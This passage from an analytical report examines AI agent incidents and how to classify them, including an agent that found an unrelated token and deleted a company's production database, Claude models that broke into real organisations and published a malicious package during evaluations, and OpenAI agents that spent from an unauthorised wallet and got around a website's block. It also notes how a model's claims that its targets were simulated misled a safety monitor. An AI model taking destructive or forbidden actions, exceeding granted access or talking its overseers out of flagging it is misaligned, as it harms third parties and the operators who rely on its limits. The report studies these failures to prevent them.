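Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, accepted the first point, writing that an agent in development deleting data from the production database "should never be possible". The company began separating the two databases automatically, gave the agent access to its documentation, and promised a mode in which users can plan without the agent changing anything. According to Replit's current documentation, the agent reads live data through a read-only copy. Under this arrangement, an agent that ignores a freeze could still wreck the development database. Wang and colleagues' replication also supports the ordering, since no model wiped live records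 once the tests had a temporary database.

The case meets the narrow definition if SaaStr's intention is what counts, because SaaStr wanted two databases and had only one. But Replit had built its product that way on purpose, so by Replit's intention the setup merely lacked a safeguard, which fits only the wide definition. This problem will come up whenever one company designs the environment and another relies on it.

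### A token for web addresses that could delete a database

PocketOS makes software that rental businesses, mostly car rental firms, use to manage bookings, payments and vehicles. It lost its production database on Friday, April 24, 2026. There are two first-party accounts of the loss. PocketOS's founder, Crane, posted *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing* the next day, while the data was still missing. Abdelwahab's *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that* was published after the recovery and gives the side of Railway, which hosted the database.

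The agent was Cursor running Claude Opus 4.6. It was doing a routine job in staging, a test copy of the live system, when it found mismatched credentials. It decided to solve the problem by deleting a volume, which is a virtual disk. It needed a token to do that, so it searched for one and found it in a file unrelated to the job. It then sent Railway one request to delete the volume, and nine seconds later the live database stored on it was gone.

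PocketOS had created the token to add and remove custom domains, the web addresses for its services. The token could also do anything else Railway's programming interface allows, including deleting volumes. Crane writes that nobody at PocketOS knew this and that Railway gave no warning when they created the token.

Crane and Abdelwahab disagree about whether a safer token was available. Crane says that Railway's tokens can't be limited by operation, environment or resource. Abdelwahab replies that Railway offers tokens for a whole account, one workspace, or one project and even a single environment within it. PocketOS's token had the widest scope. Abdelwahab concedes that the process didn't make the choice obvious and that the easiest route gave more access than the job required.

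A narrower token like the one Abdelwahab describes might not have saved the data. Custom domains usually belong to a live site, so a token for managing them would probably have needed access to the production environment, where the volume was. PocketOS needed a token that could change domains but not delete volumes. Abdelwahab mentions finer permissions only for outside apps that users log in to through Railway. Crane therefore seems wrong about limits by environment but largely right about limits by operation.

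Railway's dashboard already held deleted volumes for 48 hours, so a person using it would have had two days to notice a mistaken deletion. An agent with a token had no such delay, because the API deleted volumes immediately and without confirmation. A reply in sungkhum's forum thread, *Any changes to protect database backups from volume delete?*, confirms this difference between the dashboard and the API and adds that the API now has the same delay.

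Crane reported that the backups were on the same volume and were lost with it, and quoted a line in Railway's documentation that wiping a volume deletes all its backups. The newest copy that PocketOS could restore was three months old. Railway also kept disaster backups at another site, even for customers who hadn't asked for them. The deletion had made the backups look unavailable in the dashboard, and more than 30 hours later Railway still couldn't tell Crane whether recovery was possible. Railway eventually restored all the data.

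By then, rental firms and their customers had suffered harm. On Saturday morning, people arrived to pick up cars, and the firms had no record of who they were. Crane spent the day helping the firms reconstruct bookings from payment records, calendars and emails.

The model contributed a good deal to the incident. Nobody had asked it to delete anything, and it went looking for a credential that nobody had given it. Afterwards it wrote that it had guessed the deletion would affect only staging. It also quoted a rule against "destructive/irreversible git commands". Read literally, that rule covers only Git, not a hosting company's interface, but a careful model would have applied the reason behind it. Neither account explains how the agent came to use the live volume's identifier. The agent said only that it hadn't checked whether staging and production shared the identifier.

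The order of the faults was as follows:

1. PocketOS, following Railway's default route, created a token for domains that could also delete volumes. This is the earliest point at which a correct setup would have prevented the harm, provided that the token allowed domain changes and nothing else.
2. PocketOS stored the token in a file that an agent working on staging could read. Keeping it elsewhere would also have blocked this route.
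3. The model chose to delete a volume, used a token meant for another purpose, and didn't check which environment the volume belonged to.
4. Railway's interface carried out the deletion immediately.
5. The deletion also removed the ordinary backups from view, which turned a short interruption into a long one.

The case meets the narrow definition because the token allowed far more than the domain management PocketOS intended. The missing delay and confirmation would meet the wide definition by themselves.

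When Crane first reported the incident, Railway's chief executive answered, "We have evals for this." Abdelwahab describes continuous tests of Railway's own assistant, which holds every destructive change for the user to review. Cursor's agent used the interface directly, not through that assistant, so such tests would not have covered its actions.

### Three evaluations with an open network path

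The models in those two cases lacked accurate information about what they could access, and in a series of cybersecurity evaluations Anthropic gave its models false information about it. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) disclosed on July 30 that Claude had entered the real systems of three organisations during tests that were supposed to be sealed off.

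The tests were capture-the-flag exercises, in which a model has to break into a fictional target and retrieve a hidden piece of information, the "flag". Irregular, a company that builds such exercises, supplied the environments. Anthropic told Claude in the prompt that it was in a simulation and had no internet access. Because of a misunderstanding between the companies, the machines were online, and neither company knew. The models also ran without the safeguards against misuse that Anthropic adds to its released products, because the tests were meant to measure what the models could do.

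Anthropic began looking for such cases after OpenAI reported on July 21 that its models had broken out of a test environment through an unknown software flaw. Anthropic searched 141,006 runs and found three incidents, involving six runs, the earliest in April. In these incidents the path out was already open, so Claude didn't need to break out. None of the organisations had contacted Anthropic, and the two it managed to reach hadn't noticed the intrusion. Claude had orders to attack, but nobody wanted it to attack a real company, so these count as no-attacker incidents.

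A longer reassessment, which Anthropic published in September, adds detail and corrects parts of the July account.

In the first incident, Claude Opus 4.7 had to find the name of a user of a fictional company's chat application. It attacked the intended target for most of the session without success. It then looked for anything else that belonged to the company and found the website of a real business with a nearly identical name. In four runs it broke into that business's systems, taking credentials and reaching a database with several hundred rows of live data. In the run that Anthropic studied most closely, it downloaded users' email addresses and chat histories and deleted a user's account. Its reasoning described the site and its users as real, but the model assumed the business was part of the exercise because the name matched and the site was reachable.

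In the second, Claude Mythos 5 read a document telling the fictional company's staff to install a software package that didn't exist on PyPI, a public library of Python code. It decided to publish a malicious package under that name. Publishing there requires an account, and an account requires an email address, so Claude spent hundreds of steps trying to get one, at one point looking for money to pay for a phone number. The package was online for about an hour and ran on 15 real systems, all of which Anthropic believes belonged to security firms that check new packages. One of them leaked its credentials, which Claude used to enter the firm's live database.

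The third incident involved an internal research model about as capable as Mythos 5. Irregular's setup kept the model's target running for only 24 hours, so the target shut down partway through the exercise. While searching for it, the model reached the internet, spent a long time testing whether the connection was real, and concluded that it was in a sealed replica. It scanned about 9,000 addresses. It mistook some nearby machines, which belonged to unrelated parties, for other contestants' targets and broke into them. Eventually it recognised a real company's name, declared the company out of scope and stopped.

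The faults in each incident came in this order:

| Order | Opus 4.7 | Mythos 5 | Research model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Earliest point of prevention | The network was open. | The network was open. | The network was open. |
| 2. | The prompt denied internet access and set no limits on targets. | The prompt denied internet access and set no limits on targets. | The prompt denied internet access and set no limits on targets. |
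| 3. | The fictional company had almost the same name as a real one. | The exercise named a package that anybody could register in a real library. | The target shut down and the model had no way to end the task. |
| 4. The model's error | It attacked a business it described as real without checking for permission. | It explained away signs that its targets were real. | It took other people's machines for part of the contest. |
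| 5. | Nobody was monitoring the run closely enough to stop it. | Nobody was monitoring the run closely enough to stop it. | Nobody was monitoring the run closely enough to stop it. |

In its September assessment, Anthropic said the incidents would not have occurred if the environments had been isolated as intended, which supports the first row. The cases therefore meet the narrow definition, although Anthropic has changed its mind about how much the models were also to blame. A fix at the third row, such as a different fictional name, would have been less reliable because Opus 4.7 might have found another business instead.

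The missing exit seems to have mattered a great deal in the third incident. Anthropic replayed the research model from several points in its transcript after adding an instruction that it could end the task without penalty if the environment had failed. When replayed from the point where it found its target gone, the model gave up within four turns every time. The August scan of further transcripts also found a fourth incident, from January 2026, in which an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 accidentally cut off its own target. It tried to abort the task but failed because of a fault in Anthropic's harness. It tried to give up seven more times and eventually broke into a third party's system. SecurityWeek's *Widened Scan Turns Up Fourth Rogue Claude Cyber Incident* names Irregular as the partner in that case too.

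### Why a false statement is worse than none

If a model is told that it has no network path to real systems but one is open, it can reach those systems and has reason to believe they are fake.

Suppose the prompt leads a model to assign a 1% probability to being on the real internet. It then sees a sign that is ten times as likely on the real internet as in a simulation. By Bayes' rule, the odds rise from 1:99 to 10:99, a probability of 9%, so the model could reasonably dismiss that sign. After three independent signs of the same strength, the odds are 1,000:99 and the probability is 91%, so the model should conclude that it is probably on the real internet. A target that merely looks real is much weaker evidence because, as Anthropic notes, exercises often copy realistic details.

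Mythos 5 had far more than three signs that the systems were real. Anthropic showed the outputs from its run one at a time to fresh copies of the same model, which judged 79% of them to come from real systems. During the run, the model had clearly acknowledged such evidence in about 1% of its steps. The false statement can explain why the model started with the wrong belief, but it doesn't explain well why the model kept that belief for well over a thousand steps. Mythos 5 has also taken unauthorised actions on the live internet in a test by the UK AI Security Institute, which had deliberately given it internet access, so such behaviour can occur without a false denial of access.

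The model's mistaken belief can also mislead the software that supervises it. When Anthropic ran one of its existing monitors on the Mythos 5 transcript, the monitor flagged about 1% of the actions because it was misled by the model's repeated assurances that everything was simulated. When Anthropic removed the model's reasoning, the monitor flagged about half.

Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) now asks outside evaluators to phrase boundaries as instructions, such as "You should not access the internet", instead of claims, such as "You do not have internet access". If the network is open, the claim is false, and the model can explain the contradiction by deciding that the internet is simulated. The instruction applies whether or not the network is open. It would also have removed Opus 4.7's argument that a site must be in scope because it was reachable.

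But instructions become less effective as a run continues. When Anthropic replayed Mythos 5's run and inserted a reminder to stay within the named systems, the model stopped in 90% of replays if the reminder was the last thing it had read, and in 40% if it had taken three more turns since. Anthropic therefore also asks evaluators to check before every evaluation that the network is sealed, confirm that the task can be solved, list what is in and out of scope, and monitor runs as they happen.

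### The same fault with a different model

The three models reacted differently once they saw signs that their targets were real. Opus 4.7 recognised that it had reached a real business and continued, while the research model stopped. Mythos 5 noticed that publishing its package on the real internet would be an attack and "NOT okay", but then concluded again that it was in a simulation. It cited genuine security certificates that it didn't recognise, and took the system date, which was in 2026, as proof that the environment was staged.

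These incidents are a weak basis for ranking the models, because each model had a different exercise, saw different evidence and had already done different things by the time the evidence appeared. Anthropic notes that the pattern would fit the idea that more advanced models respond better, but cautions that these were isolated incidents and not a controlled comparison.

The September experiments show how fragile such a ranking would be. Anthropic replayed the research model's run from the moment it recognised the real company, allowing up to ten more actions each time. The model backed off in only 5.5% of these replays, so the good outcome of the original run was probably luck. It never backed off when the researchers replaced the company's name with a fictional one, and it always backed off when they inserted a statement into its reasoning that the target was real.

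The other two models responded to different kinds of information. Opus 4.7 had already identified the business as real, so a registration record for a company several years old made almost no difference, and it still engaged with the site in about two-thirds of replays. A banner stating that access was not permitted cut this to 23%, mostly reading without changing anything, and a direct note from the operator cut it to zero. At one point in the run, stronger evidence of a real system raised the share of replays in which Mythos 5 acknowledged that the target might be real from about 11% to 88%, but its behaviour barely changed. It stopped uploading the package by its original route only when a line stated unambiguously that the host was on the public internet, and even then it looked for a simulated alternative in 22% of replays.

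Anthropic then gave different models the same transcripts, each cut off just before a harmful step, and measured how often each model declined to take that step. The figures below are approximate.

| Incident replayed | The model originally involved | Claude Opus 5 | Claude Mythos 5.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.7 | 17% | Just under 50% | 82% |
| Mythos 5 | 23% | 100% | 85% |
| Research model | Near 0% | Near 0% | 75% |

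With the same setup and history, the choice of model could determine whether the result was an intrusion or a harmless near miss. Opus 5 always avoided the harmful step in one situation and almost never avoided it in another, so an operator can't assume that a newer model will handle every version of the fault. Even Mythos 5.1 took the harmful step in roughly a fifth of these replays.

The replays are limited as a comparison because each model had to continue from another model's actions and had only one turn to respond. Anthropic therefore also ran models from the start in simulated exercises that they couldn't solve without going outside the permitted scope. Mythos 5 took at least one severely harmful action in 82% of 150 runs, against 33% for Mythos 5.1, 31% for Opus 5 and 12% for Sonnet 5. These rates are probably higher than in normal use, because the software running the exercises was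 actively trying to provoke bad behaviour. The models that did harm generally wrote, correctly, that the systems or people they were dealing with were fake.

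## Collecting cases from databases, bug reports and postmortems

Anthropic could replay its incidents because it had the full transcripts, but outsiders rarely get such complete records. Ezell and colleagues point out that incident reporting relies largely on public data, which leaves out useful but sensitive material such as an agent's browser history and its chain of thought (the reasoning it writes down as it works).

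That leaves three main kinds of public source: incident databases, bug reports, and postmortems, which are accounts that companies publish of their own failures. Suppose the shop's agent has just erased the customer table. If a journalist hears about it, the loss may reach a database. If the developer blames the coding tool, they may file a bug report, and if the tool's maker investigates, it may publish a postmortem. But the shop may well restore a backup and tell nobody, and then no collection will include the incident.

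### Incident databases

The AI Incident Database accepts reports from anyone. Most are news articles, and editors group reports about the same event into one incident. Optional labels separate realized from potential harm and record likely technical causes. But Kumar and colleagues compared the main databases and found that none consistently required all the details needed to study agents, such as what the agent's tools could do, how the event began and whether a safeguard worked.

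The OECD's monitor builds its entries from clusters of news stories and labels them by machine, which makes them awkward to count. OECD's *OpenAI Investigates AI Agents Escaping Containment and Causing Security Breaches* (2026) puts breaches at several companies, including Hugging Face and Modal, into a single entry. Its summary adds that "no agents left OpenAI's network", which is hard to reconcile with the breaches unless it means that the programs kept running on OpenAI's own computers. The label's rationale cites what "the article explicitly mentions", so an error in the news story can pass into the monitor.

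Combining databases can make a collection look larger than it is. MIT's AI Incident Tracker, for example, adds new labels to records from the AI Incident Database, so adding the two totals counts the same events twice.

METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, keeps a smaller and more selective list, *Documented AI Agent Incidents*, with 44 entries. Eighteen come from METR's own capability tests, 24 from public documents, and 2 from companies that shared them anonymously. Of the 24 public cases, 21 come from Anthropic's system cards, the reports it publishes with new models, and 3 from an OpenAI blog post. These numbers depend heavily on which companies publish such cases. In its own results, METR found more than 100 solutions that it judged to be cheating, and it kept the most interesting incidents from a quick review.

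METR grades each incident for overreach (how far the agent knowingly went beyond its task) and deception (what it did to avoid detection). Both scales have four tiers, defined by how much oversight would have caught or stopped the behaviour, and a Claude model then ranks the incidents within each tier. In 25 cases the agent showed some overreach and some deception. In 5 cases it took steps that could have fooled the user even on closer review, but no agent effectively disabled monitoring or erased the logs.

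METR's list includes only incidents in which an agent deliberately acted against its user's intention. The shop's agent would not qualify, because it did not know that the tests it ran pointed at the live database. The list is therefore of little help in finding setup faults, though it is a good source of cases of bad judgement. Some entries may involve both, for instance if an agent knowingly used a permission that nobody had meant to grant, but the grades would reflect only the agent's behaviour.

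### How the Agent Incident Registry chose its records

The Agent Incident Registry has the most useful design for this subject because it covers only agents and closely related systems and has strict rules for evidence. Kumar and colleagues built it in three steps.

1. They searched 17 kinds of source, including other incident databases, security advisories, companies' disclosures, academic demonstrations, and press and court records. This produced 602 candidates.
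2. They linked candidates that had the same identifier, source or quotation, the same company and date, or a similar title. A curator reviewed every proposed link. Merging the duplicates removed 115 candidates and left 487 records.
3. They required at least one web page that they could actually retrieve, and a word-for-word quotation from it that established the event or the flaw. Another 52 leads had no retrievable page. Those sit in a separate quarantine and count towards no statistic.

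When the original source was unavailable, a secondary report could support a record at medium confidence. This happened 30 times. Meeting this rule establishes that somebody made a claim, but not that it is true.

The Registry records what happened to people separately from how the event became public. Under its strict definition of realized harm, a successful attack by researchers on a live product normally counts only as a demonstrated capability. Of the 285 records that came from research demonstrations or from researchers reporting flaws to vendors, 5 involved realized harm. Of the other 202, which cover attacks in the wild and failures without an attacker, 179 did. Overall, 184 of 487 records (38%) involved realized harm, but that share would fall if researchers published more demonstrations, even if agents caused as much harm as before.

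One prolific source can have the same effect. A generative AI system, such as one built on a language model, took the action itself in 336 records, and 75 of these came from a single security research site. None of the 75 involved realized harm, so leaving them out raises the share of records with realized harm from 24% to 31%.

The Registry has no label for a faulty setup. The shop's loss would count as a "safety failure" with realized harm, and so would a loss caused by a model's mistake in a sound setup. The field for the agent's access to tools might have helped to distinguish the two, but it is marked "unknown" in all 487 records. For 390 of the records, the sources don't show whether any safeguard worked. An investigator can use the Registry to find candidate cases but then has to read the original sources to learn what the operator intended.

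Kumar and colleagues acknowledge other weaknesses. They searched in English. Their second reviewer could see the first reviewer's labels, so it is unknown how often two reviewers would have agreed independently. They also disclose, as a conflict of interest, that their employer sells security products for agents.

### Bug reports

People who file bug reports were usually using the software when it failed, and they often include version numbers, error messages and the exact commands they ran. Many AI tools have public issue trackers on GitHub, so researchers can collect these reports in bulk.

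*What Breaks When LLMs Code?* (Al Hasan and Biswas, 2026) gathered 16,586 issues from 13 repositories, including Claude Code's. Three language models voted on which issues described safety failures, which left 789. Three people then read those and confirmed 547. An issue could have several labels. The most common were violations of a constraint or instruction (221 issues), destructive operations (134), bypassed authorization (100), forgotten context (89) and deception (86). "Deception" here means that the agent claimed to have done something without evidence that it had, whatever its reasons.

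150 reports were rated critical and 176 high on a five-point scale that combines damage with repair effort. Together these make up about 60% of the total. One critical case began when a developer asked Claude Code to set up cloud services for a small development dataset. The agent chose an enterprise database at $375 a month for 35 megabytes of data and created duplicate services. Six months later the developer found a bill of $2,400 for something that should have cost about $30. The case is a candidate for the wide definition used here because the agent had no spending limit, although the report gives no sign of an unintended setting.

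Not every report in the set describes actual harm. Al Hasan and Biswas's example of losing working features is an agent that relied on an eight-day-old file and proposed deleting a working login system. The user caught the mistake in time, and in the quoted exchange the agent wrote that it "would have broken a working production system".

In this dataset, 134 reports carry the label "Tool & API Misconfiguration". An API is the interface through which one program uses another. Al Hasan and Biswas use the label when the agent itself configures something badly, for example by adding a code library without checking that it runs on the user's platform. That is usually the model's mistake, not a setup fault. They removed "setup errors" during the manual review, and they had already excluded six agent frameworks because tool-level and usage problems dominated those trackers. Most of what they left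 out was probably harmless, but some of it might involve benign misconfigurations.

They did try to separate failures of the model from failures of the software around it (the scaffolding), but in a sample of only 15 reports. They attributed 9 to the model and 6 to the scaffolding. Their examples of scaffolding failures include "unauthorized operations", which describes what an agent did, not what was wrong with its software.

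### Counting bugs and counting losses

Three other studies collected bugs whether or not they had harmed anyone. *Engineering Pitfalls in AI Coding Tools* (Zhang, Dai and colleagues) covers closed bug reports for Claude Code, Codex and Google's Gemini CLI. *An Empirical Study of Bugs in Modern LLM Agent Frameworks* (Zhu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) covers CrewAI and LangChain, two software kits for building agents. *When Agents Fail* (Islam, Ayon and colleagues, 2026) covers agents built with such kits. The researchers reviewed 4,341 posts and code samples from Stack Overflow, GitHub and Hugging Face's forums and kept 1,268.

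The table compares the three studies that took all their bug or incident reports from GitHub issue trackers. It leaves out the 185 research papers that Al Hasan and Biswas also reviewed.

| Study | Issues at the start | Kept | Most common causes | Removed along the way |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Al Hasan and Biswas | 16,586 | 547 | Mishandled priorities among instructions (45%), blindness to security risks (26%), hallucination (25%); causes can overlap | Setup errors, feature requests, bugs without operational impact |
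| Zhang and colleagues | 26,675 | 3,864 | API and integration errors (21%), configuration and setup (16%), user interface (11%) | Duplicates, obsolete features, user misuse, users' configuration errors |
| Zhu and colleagues | 2,773 | 998 | Developers misusing the framework's API (33%), incompatible API changes (22%), documentation that doesn't match the software (8%) | Usage questions, typing errors in documentation, infrastructure problems |

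The 613 bugs behind the high configuration figure in the second row are mostly defects in the products, such as failed updates, mishandled file paths and misleading documentation. Zhang and colleagues removed reports caused by users' own configuration errors, so they would have excluded the shop's settings file with the wrong database address. In the framework study, "configuration misalignment" accounts for only 53 of 998 bugs.

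Most of these bugs also did no damage beyond wasting time, because a broken agent often can't act at all. The largest group of symptoms in Zhang and colleagues' data is failed communication with a server (708 bugs), followed by trouble with the terminal (542). The symptoms closest to harm make up less than 3% of the bugs: 38 unauthorized modifications, 41 other silent or unauthorized actions, 22 unexpected charges and 8 leaked credentials. Other groups may include some further damage, such as edits to the wrong files.

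Zhu and colleagues classify 781 of their 998 bugs as "functional errors", meaning the system keeps running but does something wrong. They mention duplicated runs among the consequences of bugs in the execution stage. A duplicated run would fall into the same category whether it printed a summary twice or charged a customer twice.

A bug count also gives every defect the same weight, so Asana's single coding error, which may have exposed information from about 1,000 customers, counts the same as a flickering menu. People are also more likely to report some failures than others. Zhang and colleagues attribute only 10% of bugs to the AI's logic and behaviour, but suspect that this is partly because developers report whatever blocks their work and tolerate or correct poor output. Islam and colleagues add that many developers now take their problems to a chatbot, which leaves no public post to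 collect.

Counting harm requires a different rule for duplicates than counting bugs does. If ten people report losing files to the same bug, a maintainer will sensibly keep one report open and mark the other nine as duplicates, because there is only one defect to fix, but there were still ten incidents. Zhang and colleagues dropped reports that maintainers had marked as duplicates, as did Al Hasan and Biswas. A researcher counting harm should go back to those reports, merge only the ones that describe the same loss to the same person, and record that the remaining incidents share a cause.

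### Postmortems and company disclosures

A company can check things that nobody else can, including its logs, its settings and what its engineers meant to do, so the clearest cases in the previous two sections came from first-hand accounts. But the company also decides which incidents to investigate, which to publish and what to call them.

OpenAI's agent cases show that company disclosures are valuable but can come late. The company set up a disclosure page after its agents hacked Hugging Face in July 2026. *In transparency push, OpenAI discloses six more incidents of agents going rogue* (Forlini, 2026) covers the first reports under the new disclosure framework. A month later the page had 19 cases, according to *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (Forlini, 2026). The earliest dated from January and the latest from October 6, but most had happened in May or June and were discovered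 or made public only months later.

In one of them, on June 26, a model under test needed money to complete a task. It found a cryptocurrency wallet that the testers had not given it and paid from it. Its chain of thought shows that it questioned whether it had permission, then reasoned that the wallet was public and its contents were "effectively abandoned". OpenAI discovered this in September. In another case, a government website blocked an agent's request for hospital data. The agent got around the block and downloaded 24 years of records, although it had questioned several times whether this was ethical. A second model, which graded the work, marked some of the resulting answers correct.

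OpenAI disclosed those passages of reasoning, which are strong evidence that the models' judgement was poor. It presents all 19 cases as misalignment, meaning that the model did something its developer had not authorized and would not have wanted. The remedies suggest that the setup mattered too. OpenAI says that it has since "blocked models from accessing the live internet during training or evaluation", strengthened its security controls and extended its monitoring. If that block had been in place in June, the models could not have reached the wallet or the government website. Both cases may therefore fit the wide definition. Whether they meet the narrow one depends on whether the testers meant to leave the internet open, which Forlini's account doesn't establish.

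A vendor's incentive to call an accident a misconfiguration can reverse when it runs the tests itself. An open network would then be its own engineers' mistake, whereas misalignment is a research problem that every developer shares. OpenAI's label may still be right, but a collector should classify the case by the events described, not the heading.

The 19 published reports also can't be treated as a complete list. TechSpot's *OpenAI's rogue AI problem grows as more than 100 organizations receive warnings* (2026) reports that by September 26 OpenAI had notified over 100 organisations of "misaligned agent activity" linked to its models. One case can involve many organisations, so this doesn't prove that dozens of cases remain unpublished.

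At least one case became public because outsiders found it. OpenAI's agents had taken over a German wiki and used it as a message board. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI confirms the wiki incident and promises a disclosure framework within weeks*, Reuters reported that the company's leadership had known about it for weeks. Engadget's *OpenAI responds after report exposed another incident* reproduces a statement in which OpenAI said it had considered the wiki incident similar to examples of misalignment it had already shared, and accepted that its disclosure practices "need to expand".

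Outside investigators can help, but the company may limit what they examine. OpenAI published a 37-page postmortem of the Hugging Face attack on the same day that the research groups METR and Redwood Research released a 91-page analysis. Fortune (2026) reports that OpenAI had asked the two groups to look only at July 7 to 13. Their analysis is therefore little help in checking OpenAI's account of earlier decisions, such as how to set up the test environment.

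A second account from somebody with different interests is worth looking for. PocketOS's founder and its hosting company disagreed about whether a safer token existed, and each turned out to be partly right. Later versions of an account can also correct earlier ones, as Anthropic's September reassessment did for parts of its July disclosure. A collector should treat all accounts of an incident as sources for one case, note the date of each, and say which one supports each fact.

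### A vendor's collection that doesn't add up

Some collections mix all of these sources. Cyera, which sells data-security software, published one in May 2026, *Agent-Inflicted Damage* (Halamish and Tokarev, 2026). Halamish and Tokarev began with 7,246 reports from the AI Incident Database, OECD trackers, the security press, practitioners and others. They cleaned and clustered the reports with a series of prompts to Claude Opus 4.7, then reviewed the results manually, which left 344 cases relevant to businesses. They counted 188 of these in which an AI system did harm in a company's live systems without an attacker.

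The three categories contain 59 cases of poor access control or bypassed safeguards, 22 of exposed data and secrets, and 137 of "real-world damage". These add up to 218, 30 more than 188. Some cases might belong to two categories, or the categories might include cases from the wider set of 344, but neither explanation appears in the article.

The breakdown of real-world damage appears once in the text and once in a chart, with different figures.

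| Type of damage | Text | Chart |
|---|---|---|
| Deleted data and destroyed code | 65 | 69 |
| Service disruption | 30 | 30 |
| Hidden corruption | 23 | 29 |
| Financial harm | 19 | 10 |
| Total | 137 | 138 |

The chart's own description gives the total as 137. The chart and the text differ most on financial harm, for which the chart has about half as many cases. The number of data-exposure cases also seems to change, from 22 in the list of categories to 18 in a later passage that calls them "data loss".

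Some of the cases don't fit the collection's subject. One concerns a Sears customer-service chatbot whose records were in a publicly accessible database. That may well have been a misconfiguration, but the description doesn't mention an agent taking any action. The service disruption category includes robotaxis that froze in traffic. The article opens by saying that PocketOS's agent deleted the database and "then its backups", but a single request removed both from view, and the hosting company later recovered the data.

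The article ends by recommending controls of the kind that security companies sell and claims, without describing any test, that they would have prevented most of the 344 cases. The collection is still useful as a list of leads, because many of its examples cite a numbered GitHub issue that anyone can read. In one example, a user asked Claude Code to close a single trading position, and the agent moved about 1,446 USDT, a digital currency tied to the dollar, from one of the user's wallets to another. Anyone collecting cases can reclassify them from the original reports without relying on Cyera's totals.

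### What the law requires companies to report

Mandatory reporting could fill some of these gaps, because companies could not choose which cases to reveal. But the current European and Californian rules would capture few benign misconfigurations. They apply mainly to developers of the most capable models, and their reporting requirements depend on how severe the outcome was.

Article 55 of the EU's AI Act requires providers of general-purpose models that pose "systemic risk" to report serious incidents to the AI Office, within 15 days in most cases and within two days for the most severe (Fortune, 2026). The Act defines a serious incident by its results: death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of laws protecting fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment. The code of practice that OpenAI signed sets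 deadlines for security breaches and serious harm, and The Next Web notes that the German wiki fits neither category cleanly. The European Commission confirmed that OpenAI had sent it a report about the wiki but would not say when the report had arrived.

Fortune also writes that no US legislation requires OpenAI to disclose such incidents. California does have a reporting law, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act of 2025, but its threshold is much higher. As enacted, it requires developers of frontier models to tell the state about a "critical safety incident", normally within 15 days. The term covers four things:

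- tampering with or theft of a model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model) that leads to death or injury
- harm from a catastrophic risk, which the law ties to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries or more than $1 billion in damage
- loss of control over a model that causes death or injury
- a model deceiving its developer to get around controls, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk

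OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* uses both terms, listing investigations of "serious incidents" and "critical safety incidents" among the possible inputs to the company's risk assessments.

Applying these definitions to cases from the earlier sections gives roughly the following results. The results are interpretations of the rules, not a regulator's decisions.

| Case | EU rules for model providers | Californian law |
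|---|---|---|
| SaaStr's deleted records | Unlikely, since the data came back | No |
| PocketOS's lost database | Arguable, as serious harm to property | No |
| Claude's intrusions during evaluations | Arguable, as security breaches | No |
| Asana's exposed projects | Unlikely, because the fault was in Asana's connector | No |
| Yue's deleted emails | No | No |

The Asana case might instead fall under data-protection law, which has its own duty to report breaches of personal data. The shop's loss would almost certainly not appear in any AI register, because the shop doesn't develop models and a few thousand customer records are unlikely to count as serious harm to property.

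Even when a case qualifies, the report may not become public. California's law exempts these reports from public-records requests and provides for anonymised annual summaries. These summaries could support a rough count, but they are unlikely to contain enough about permissions or prompts for a reader to identify a setup fault.

### A minimum record for each case

According to The Decoder, METR recommends that an investigation establish which models were involved, under what conditions, and which safeguards were active. A record of a benign misconfiguration needs at least seven fields. The table shows these fields for PocketOS, one of the better-documented cases.

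| Field | What to write down | What the public accounts of PocketOS provide |
|---|---|---|
| Model and version | The exact model that chose the action | Claude Opus 4.6 |
| Prompt | The request, plus standing instructions and project files | An outline of the job and some rules that the agent quoted afterwards |
| Harness | The product, its version, and its settings for approvals, retries and stored history | Cursor, with the version and settings unknown |
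| Permissions | What the operator meant to allow and what the tools could really do | Meant: change web addresses. Real: anything Railway's interface allowed, including deletion |
| Trigger | The person, timer or program that started the run | A routine job in staging, with the exact trigger unknown |
| Preceding tool outputs | What the agent had just read before the harmful step | Mismatched credentials, then a file containing a token |
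| Outcome | Who suffered what, for how long, and how anyone knows | Live data missing for more than 30 hours and rental firms without bookings, followed by full recovery |

The permissions field needs both parts because the narrow definition depends on the difference between them. The model version matters because, in Anthropic's replays, different models often behaved differently in the same situation. Public reports often omit the version, so Al Hasan and Biswas couldn't break down their results by it. They also found that reports often leave out the user's exact prompt.

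Each record should also have a permanent identifier, its sources and a short quotation supporting the main claim, as in the Registry. Fields with missing information should contain "unknown", because a later reader may take a blank permissions field as evidence that the permissions were fine.

Before adding a record, a collector should search for the same operator, date and loss under other names, because one accident may appear as a founder's post, a vendor's reply, a news story and a database entry. The collector also has to choose one unit to count and keep to it. Anthropic's July disclosure is one announcement about three incidents in six runs, so it could add one, three or six to a total.

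The PocketOS record doesn't show where the agent got the live volume's identifier, which affects the diagnosis. If a staging configuration file contained it, PocketOS had a second setup fault. If the agent looked it up and never checked which environment it belonged to, that part of the accident was the model's error. The tool outputs from the minutes before the deletion would probably show which happened.

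## Finding the cause of an incident

Most incidents have several necessary causes, meaning conditions without which the harm would not have happened if everything else had stayed the same. If the missing tool outputs turned up and showed that the PocketOS agent had looked up the live volume's identifier itself, that would establish one error by the model. But the deletion also required a token that could delete volumes, stored in a file where the agent could find it.

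The small online shop would have kept its customer records if the settings file had held the right address, if the tests' database account had not had permission to erase tables, if the test suite had not started by emptying the customer table, or if the agent had read the settings file first. Not all of these causes were faults. The suite was supposed to empty the table, and most programmers would have run it without checking the settings. An analyst needs a list of necessary causes to diagnose the incident, but also a standard for how each part should have been.

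### One cause, all causes or an experiment

The simplest method is to give each incident one primary cause. The shares then add up to 100% and are easy to chart, but they depend heavily on the rule for choosing the cause. When a report names several causes, Wang and colleagues take the one closest to the agent's decision. The case histories above instead use the earliest point at which a correct setup would have prevented the harm. For PocketOS, the cause closest to the decision is that the model deleted a volume without checking which one it was, and the earliest is the token. Both rules fit the facts, but because a setup exists before the model acts, the earliest-point rule tends to attribute incidents to setup faults and the closest-cause rule to the model's errors.

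Wang and colleagues' labelling guide adds to this effect because it allows "unchecked authority" only when no other label fits. If an agent with excessive permissions also acts on the wrong database, the incident is labelled "wrong target" and the permissions are not counted.

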